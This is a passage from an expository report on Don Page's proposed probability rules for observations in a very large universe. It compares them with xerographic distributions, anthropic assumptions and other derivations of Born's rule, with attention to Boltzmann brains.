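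In *Spacetime Average Density (SAD) Cosmological Measures* (2014), Page still thought that Agnesi weighting fitted observations better than any other proposal that avoided unproven hypotheses, but he called it "admittedly quite ad hoc" and saw no obvious reason why it should be right. His alternative was to count observations per unit of spacetime, from the beginning of the universe up to some time t. This average density rises as life appears, falls after the stars burn out and then levels off at the density of Boltzmann brains. Averaging over all of an endless spacetime fails because a finite number of ordinary observers contributes nothing to an average over an infinite volume.

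The Maximal Average Density (MAD) measure stops counting when the average density is highest. In Page's toy model, the probability of being a Boltzmann brain is then about 2ε, where ε is a relative density of perhaps 10^(−10^42). But this measure gives no weight to anyone who lives after the peak, which Page found implausible. His Biased Average Density (BAD) measure spreads the stopping point over all times, with more weight on times when the average is changing quickly, and the probability becomes about 4ε. Both measures avoid an arbitrary function of time, but Page described them as rather ad hoc too. Both also set the stopping point according to where the observers are, so their success against Boltzmann brains largely follows from how they are defined.

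### Infinite space

These proposals deal with endless time, but they assume that space is finite at each moment. If space is infinite, the average density depends on the order in which one counts the regions, and the ambiguity described at the start of the report returns.

Born's rule requires a normalized quantum state, but Page (2012), in *Normalized Observational Probabilities from Unnormalizable Quantum States or Phase-Space Distributions*, showed that other rules require only that the relative probabilities of the observations have a finite sum. In one of his examples, the state gives equal weight to infinitely many energy levels, so it cannot be normalized. If level J contributes 2^−J to observation J, the probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1.

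Page admitted that infinite space is harder. An observation that depends on only one region can occur no matter what is happening in infinitely many others, and summing over all those possibilities seems to give infinity again.

### A general formula with open weights

The 2022 journal version of *Possibilities for Probabilities* does not settle on one rule. Page instead gives a general formula based on his awareness operators, whose expectation values give the relative probabilities of conscious perceptions. Where the quantum state describes a superposition of ordinary spacetimes, it becomes:

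p_j = w_j Σ_k E_k ∫ W_k(x) n_jk(x) d⁴x

E_k is the weight of spacetime k in the quantum state, and n_jk(x) is the density at location x of the brain states, or other arrangements of matter, that produce observation j. The theorist must still supply W_k, a weight for location, and w_j, a weight for the kind of observation. A constant W_k gives volume weighting. Setting W_k to 1/[V(1 + t²)], where V is the volume of space at time t, combines volume averaging with Agnesi weighting.

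Page argues that the weight for location cannot depend only on local conditions, because fluctuations in the distant future would reproduce any local conditions. It must depend on something like the age of the universe. Ordinary experiments would not reveal the weight, since it would hardly vary across the tiny part of the universe where humans make observations.

The other weight, w_j, is meant to explain why we are humans even though ants are far more numerous. Page suggests that human brains produce conscious perceptions much more efficiently than ant brains do, though he doubts that complexity alone accounts for this. Without an independent theory of consciousness, w_j is close to a free parameter, so a theorist could adjust it to fix almost any failed prediction about what kind of observer we should be.

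Page has not found weights that he considers satisfactory. In the 2022 paper, he still calls Agnesi weighting ad hoc and asks for a more elegant formulation.

Page also considers raising each expectation value to a power s, as rules 6 to 9 do with c. He thinks s = 1 is the most likely value because it is the simplest, but argues that experiments do not fix it precisely. Suppose Born's rule gives a bell curve proportional to exp(−x²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. Raising it to the power s gives exp(−sx²/2σ²), which has the same center and a standard deviation of σ/√s. For 10,000 spin measurements with equal chances, the standard deviation is 50, and s = 4 would reduce it to 25. Page mistakenly wrote in both the 2017 preprint and the journal version that the standard deviation becomes s times smaller, which would give 12.5. The error does not affect his argument, because the most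 probable result is still the same as under Born's rule.

An observer could detect s only from the scatter among results they are aware of at the same time. The preprint gave the uncertainty in s as about 1/N for N such results, and the journal version corrected this to 1/√N. Estimates of scatter improve only with the square root of the number of results, so an observer would have to be aware of about a thousand results at once to measure s with a precision of 3%.

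A stronger reason to keep s at 1 is that with any other value, probabilities depend on irrelevant detail. Suppose s = 2 and two results each have probability ½ under Born's rule. If the second result comes in two equally likely shades that the observer can tell apart, the relative probabilities become ¼, 1/16 and 1/16. The first result's probability rises from ½ to ⅔ only because the observer can distinguish the two shades of the second.

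## Is the missing ingredient a law of physics or an assumption about which copy we are?

Srednicki and Hartle agree with Page that the quantum state does not determine what an observer should expect to see, but they deny that Born's rule fails. They think the rule still gives the correct probabilities for the universe as a whole, and that physicists need only add an assumption about which copy they are. They call this assumption a xerographic distribution, after photocopying.

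Suppose the universe contains N copies of us, all with exactly the same data. The distribution gives a probability ξ_A to our being the copy at location A, and these N probabilities add up to 1. If Born's rule gives the copy at A a probability p_A of seeing "up" next, our own probability of seeing "up" is

P(up) = ξ₁p₁ + ξ₂p₂ + … + ξ_N p_N

For two laboratories, one certain to get "up" and the other certain to get "down", this gives each result a probability of ½ if we are equally likely to be in either laboratory. Page's March 2010 proof uses the same weighted average, so the two sides agree about the mathematics of this case. Srednicki and Hartle see no failure of quantum theory here because a classical universe would need the same calculation.

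### Testing a theory and a distribution together

Srednicki and Hartle define a theory as a quantum state and the laws by which it evolves. They call a theory combined with a xerographic distribution a "framework", and they argue that observations test only the combination. They compare frameworks using Bayes' theorem, multiplying each framework's prior probability by the probability it gives to our data, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

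Their red-blue model is an example. In the version described earlier, all thousand cycles are red under one theory, while under the other only a hundred are red and the rest are blue. Knowing that someone saw red hardly favors either theory.

Now suppose we are equally likely to be any observer in the universe. The probability that observers exist and that we see red is

(N_R/N) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

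where N is the number of cycles, N_R the number of red ones and p the chance of an observer in each. This is almost exactly 1 for the all-red theory and 0.1 for the other, so seeing red favors the all-red theory by ten to one. If we are instead equally likely to be any observer *who sees red*, the probabilities are 1 and 0.99997, and the evidence disappears again. Giving all four frameworks equal prior probabilities leads to these results:

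| Theory | We are typical of | Probability of our data | Probability of the framework afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| all red | all observers | 1 | 0.32 |
| all red | observers who see red | 1 | 0.32 |
| mostly blue | all observers | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| mostly blue | observers who see red | 0.99997 | 0.32 |

The all-red theory is still ahead, but by less than two to one. The table also shows a weakness in the method. Assuming that we are typical only of observers who share our results makes those results as probable as the theory allows. Srednicki and Hartle say that this assumption explains the data better "trivially". If only fit to the data mattered, the narrowest group of observers would always do at least as well as any other, and it also makes theories hardest to tell apart. The conclusions must therefore depend heavily on the prior probabilities.

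Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, argued that such a test makes no sense. A coin has an actual bias, which repeated tosses reveal, but no fact about the world makes one xerographic distribution the true one, apart from the trivial fact that each observer is who they are. He used an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a hundred prisoners occupy ninety blue cells and ten red ones. A prisoner who learns that her cell is blue should spread her probability evenly over the ninety blue cells. Friederich argued that Srednicki and Hartle's method would leave her giving some probability to a distribution that still includes the red cells, even though she knows that distribution is wrong.

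This second complaint seems too strong. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives tails a 50% chance, and nobody abandons it after seeing one head. The prisoner can likewise keep the even distribution to describe what to expect before learning the color. Friederich's first point still holds. The test measures how well an assumption would have predicted our data, and there may be no further fact to discover. Later work often just chooses the distribution. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) describes it as one that "we specify by assumption", and *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) assumes throughout that we are equally likely to be any copy of our data.

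### Assuming that we are atypical

Srednicki and Hartle use the freedom to choose a distribution to deal with Boltzmann brains. They consider a universe that begins with a Big Bang and then lasts forever, producing infinitely many Boltzmann brains. Infinitely many of these have our data, though they are only a tiny fraction of the total. If we are equally likely to be any copy, we are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain and should expect our next observation to be disordered. If we instead give positive probability only to copies near the Big Bang, we are probably ordinary observers and can make predictions in the usual way.

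Srednicki and Hartle say that "we do not know" whether we are Boltzmann brains. They recommend assuming that we are atypical, because this assumption gives a framework that makes testable predictions. They hold that a series of successful predictions would support the assumption.

That support is weaker than it looks, because after the predictions succeed we have only a larger set of data, which includes memories of the successes. The same universe also produces infinitely many Boltzmann brains with those memories, and most holders of the memories never made the tests. The successes are therefore evidence only for someone who already trusts their memory, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the tests.

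The assumption about which copy we are also protects a cosmological theory from evidence. A theory with infinitely many Boltzmann brains, combined with the assumption that we are atypical, predicts the same orderly observations as a theory with no Boltzmann brains and the assumption that we are typical, so only their prior probabilities can favor one over the other. Page, by contrast, counts our orderly observations against any combination of theory and rule that makes such observations rare.

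Yet Page's own Agnesi weighting, which gives less weight to later times, was also designed to keep Boltzmann brains from dominating. His weighting applies to every observer in every universe, so it has consequences for other questions, such as the number of hard steps in evolution, whereas a distribution that concerns only us need not.

### Is this one of Page's rules?

Srednicki and Hartle suggested that being typical of all observers "appears to be equivalent" to observational averaging. The formula for the red-blue model partly confirms this. It gives the expected share of observers who see red, counting universes without observers as zero, which equals Page's relative probability under rule 5. But Page then divides by the total for all observations, which removes the factor in square brackets and leaves N_R/N. Srednicki and Hartle keep that factor when they compare theories.

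This difference can change which theory an observation favors. Suppose one theory gives a 1% chance that observers exist, in which case they all see red. A second theory makes observers certain, and half of them see red. Page's normalized probabilities of seeing red are 1 and 0.5, so seeing red favors the first theory by two to one. Srednicki and Hartle's probabilities are 0.01 and 0.5, so it favors the second by fifty to one.

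Volume weighting and volume averaging do not fit the scheme at all. Page's three averages treat the observers within a universe equally, but differ in the extra weight they give each universe on top of its whole-universe probability. The earlier example, with 2 ordinary observers in the smaller universe and 20 Boltzmann brains in the larger, shows this.

| Rule | Extra weight | Smaller universe | Larger universe | Probability of being ordinary |
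|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting | number of observers | 2 | 20 | 1/11 |
| Volume averaging | fraction of regions with an observer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10/11 |
| Observational averaging | none | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The probabilities in a xerographic distribution add up to 1 within each universe, so the distribution cannot give one universe more weight than another. *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation* (2010) contains the same result for a quantum model of the universe. If there are n copies of us and each has probability 1/n of being us, the factors of n cancel, and the total depends only on whether at least one copy exists.

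The two proposals therefore differ in substance. Srednicki and Hartle say that Born's rule still holds for the universe as a whole, which rules out any extra weight, whereas Page's preferred rule, volume averaging, requires one.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers who study anthropic reasoning, or what we can infer from our own existence as observers, face a similar choice. Bostrom's self-sampling assumption is that we should each reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. The self-indication assumption is that we should also favor theories in proportion to the number of observers they predict.

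Hartle and Srednicki's example of intelligent beings on Jupiter shows the effects of self-sampling and self-indication. Suppose one theory has 99 Jovians for every human and another has no Jovians. If the reference class includes Jovians, self-sampling gives a 1% chance of being human on the first theory and a 100% chance on the second, so being human is strong evidence against the first theory. Self-indication favors the first theory by a factor of 100, because it has 100 times as many observers, which exactly cancels that evidence.

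Self-indication also has a strange consequence, which Bostrom called the presumptuous philosopher problem. If two theories fit the evidence equally well and one has a trillion times as many observers, a philosopher who accepts self-indication could declare the theory with more observers almost certainly true without waiting for an experiment. Friederich prefers to restrict the reference class to the observers we could be, given what we already know. We know that we are human, so the class excludes the Jovians.

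Observational averaging resembles self-sampling, and volume weighting resembles self-sampling combined with self-indication. But volume weighting favors universes with more observers only within a single quantum state. Page divides by the total for each theory, so a theory isn't favored merely for containing more observers, and the presumptuous philosopher objection has less force. Volume averaging has no obvious counterpart among these assumptions, since it depends on empty regions.

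### Can infinitely many copies supply the probabilities?

Aguirre and Tegmark tried to derive Born's probabilities from the copies themselves. For a finite region, they accept Page's conclusion that the rule needs a supplement and use observational averaging. If N laboratories each prepare an electron with the same probability p of "up", the number of "up" results varies between components of the quantum state, but its average is Np. An observer who is equally likely to be in any of the N laboratories therefore sees "up" with probability p.

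This is a weak test of Page's argument. All the laboratories have the same p, so any weighting of them would give p. Page's proof relies on states in which the laboratories have different probabilities.

Aguirre and Tegmark argue that Born's rule becomes redundant in infinite space. They define a "confusion operator", which picks out the components of the quantum state in which the fraction of "up" results differs from the Born probability p by more than a small amount ε. The total squared amplitude of these components is at most 2exp(−2ε²N), where N is the number of laboratories. With 100,000 laboratories and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 4 × 10^−9, and it goes to zero as N becomes infinite. If we discard the components whose total squared amplitude is zero, a fraction p of the observers see "up" in every remaining component. The remaining components are statistically indistinguishable,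 so it no longer matters whether the quantum state collapses to one of them. Quantum uncertainty becomes uncertainty about which of the infinitely many copies one is.

The argument assumes that space is infinite and statistically uniform, with infinitely many copies of the same experiment, and that a component with zero squared amplitude can be ignored. Aguirre and Tegmark acknowledge that this second assumption replaces Born's probabilities. In a finite universe, the misleading components have a small but positive squared amplitude, and treating them as improbable for that reason already requires something like Born's rule. In an infinite universe, every list of results has zero squared amplitude, so one has to group the lists before deciding which to discard.

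Aguirre and Tegmark also have to choose how to count infinitely many copies. They count by volume and argue that the right way of counting could hardly depend on the result of a spin measurement. That is plausible for experiments in similar laboratories, but they do not compare regions with different inflationary histories, and they leave open how to assign probabilities to the quantum processes that would create the infinite space. Their argument may explain why ordinary experiments agree with Born's rule, but it gives no reason to prefer one of Page's rules over another where they disagree.

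### Can a principle of rationality supply them?

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, claimed to resolve Page's ambiguity. They work in the many-worlds interpretation, where every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch. A branch is a component of the quantum state that no longer noticeably interferes with the others. A measuring device typically splits into branches in less than 10^−20 seconds, while a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so identical copies of the observer briefly exist on different branches. Each copy can wonder which branch she is on.

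Their main premise is the epistemic separability principle. Under this principle, the probabilities an observer gives to a detector's possible readings in a measurement should depend only on the state of the observer and the detector.

To derive Born's rule for two equal amplitudes, they add a screen to a spin detector. In setup 1, the screen shows a heart for "up" and a diamond for "down". In setup 2, the symbols are the other way round. An observer interested in the detector can ignore the screen, so "down" has the same probability in both setups. An observer interested in the screen can ignore the detector, so a heart also has the same probability in both. But a heart accompanies "up" in setup 1 and "down" in setup 2. Therefore

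P₁(up) = P₁(heart) = P₂(heart) = P₂(down) = P₁(down)

and each result has probability ½. For probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓, extra screens divide the larger component into two equal parts, and a similar argument gives each of the three parts ⅓.

For copies on the same branch, Sebens and Carroll strengthen the principle by adding that where and when the copies exist should not matter either. Exchanging two identical laboratories then changes nothing, so an observer is equally likely to be in either. In general, each observer gets a weight equal to the squared amplitude of their branch, divided by the total for all observers. For Page's two laboratories, with one "up" and one "down", this gives the expected probability of ½.

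A variant of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle shows that the rule amounts to volume weighting. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and measure a spin that is equally likely to be "up" or "down". If it is "up", they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. If it is "down", they wake her only on Monday. She cannot tell the three possible awakenings apart, and they have equal weights, so on waking she should give "up" a probability of ⅔. Observational averaging would give ½.

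In the example with two universes, if all 22 observers were identical until they looked, Sebens and Carroll's rule would give a probability of only 1/11 of being ordinary. It therefore leads to the rule that Page rejected because of Boltzmann brains. It can also give an infinite total. If the number of observers on a branch grows as exp(ωt) and the branch's amplitude shrinks as exp(−γt), the total is finite only if γ is greater than ω/2. Volume averaging violates Sebens and Carroll's principle, because adding empty regions to one universe changes the probabilities without changing any observer.

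Page replied that Sebens and Carroll implicitly assume that an observation has the same probability as its branch. His formula gives different weights to different places, times and kinds of observation, so the two probabilities can differ. This shows that their conclusion needs the assumption, but not that the assumption is wrong. Part of the disagreement is explicit, since Agnesi weighting depends on time and their stronger principle rules that out.

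Sebens and Carroll's starting point is also open to dispute. They acknowledge that the same quantum state can be written with either one or two copies of the observer before she looks, and they choose two. In *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014), Kent wrote that the problems with their approach were "likely sufficient to doom their attempt".

### A law or an assumption?

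In *Born Again*, Page lists probability rules among the elements of a complete theory, alongside the dynamical laws and the quantum state. Srednicki and Hartle concede that there is a good case for calling their whole framework the "theory", so part of the dispute is about what that word covers. They still separate the theory from the assumption about which copy we are, because they think a law of nature should not mention us, a negligible part of the universe. This is a good objection to a law that says we live near the Big Bang, but a much weaker one to Page's rules, which treat all observers alike and which he requires to be fixed before anyone specifies the quantum state.

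In *Against Many Worlds*, Emily Adlam and Jacob Barandes raise a problem for both approaches. A dartboard looks the same after any rotation, but we can use this symmetry to predict where a dart will land only if the throwing has the same symmetry. In the many-worlds interpretation, all the branches exist and nothing selects one, so Adlam and Barandes see no reason why symmetries should determine an observer's probabilities. They apply this argument to Sebens and Carroll and leave the details of the cosmological case to future work.

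Adlam and Barandes also argue that many-worlds theorists cannot simply add Born's rule as a physical law, because branches and observers are not among the theory's basic ingredients. Page avoids this problem by making a large assumption, that conscious perceptions are basic elements of reality. A law could then refer to perceptions directly. He interprets the probability of a perception as a measure of how much it exists. But he agrees that nothing selects one perception at random, and Adlam and Barandes point out that numbers can obey the mathematics of probability without being probabilities, as the fractions of an object's mass in its different parts do. Page would still need to explain why a measure of existence should guide anyone's expectations.

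Scientists in a very large universe cannot do without such a principle. Srednicki and Hartle imagine an experiment to measure a constant of nature, repeated in a vast number of identical laboratories. By chance, a few laboratories get results far from the true value. A physicist who trusts her own results is assuming that her laboratory is probably not one of them, and this assumption does not follow from the quantum state or the laws of motion.
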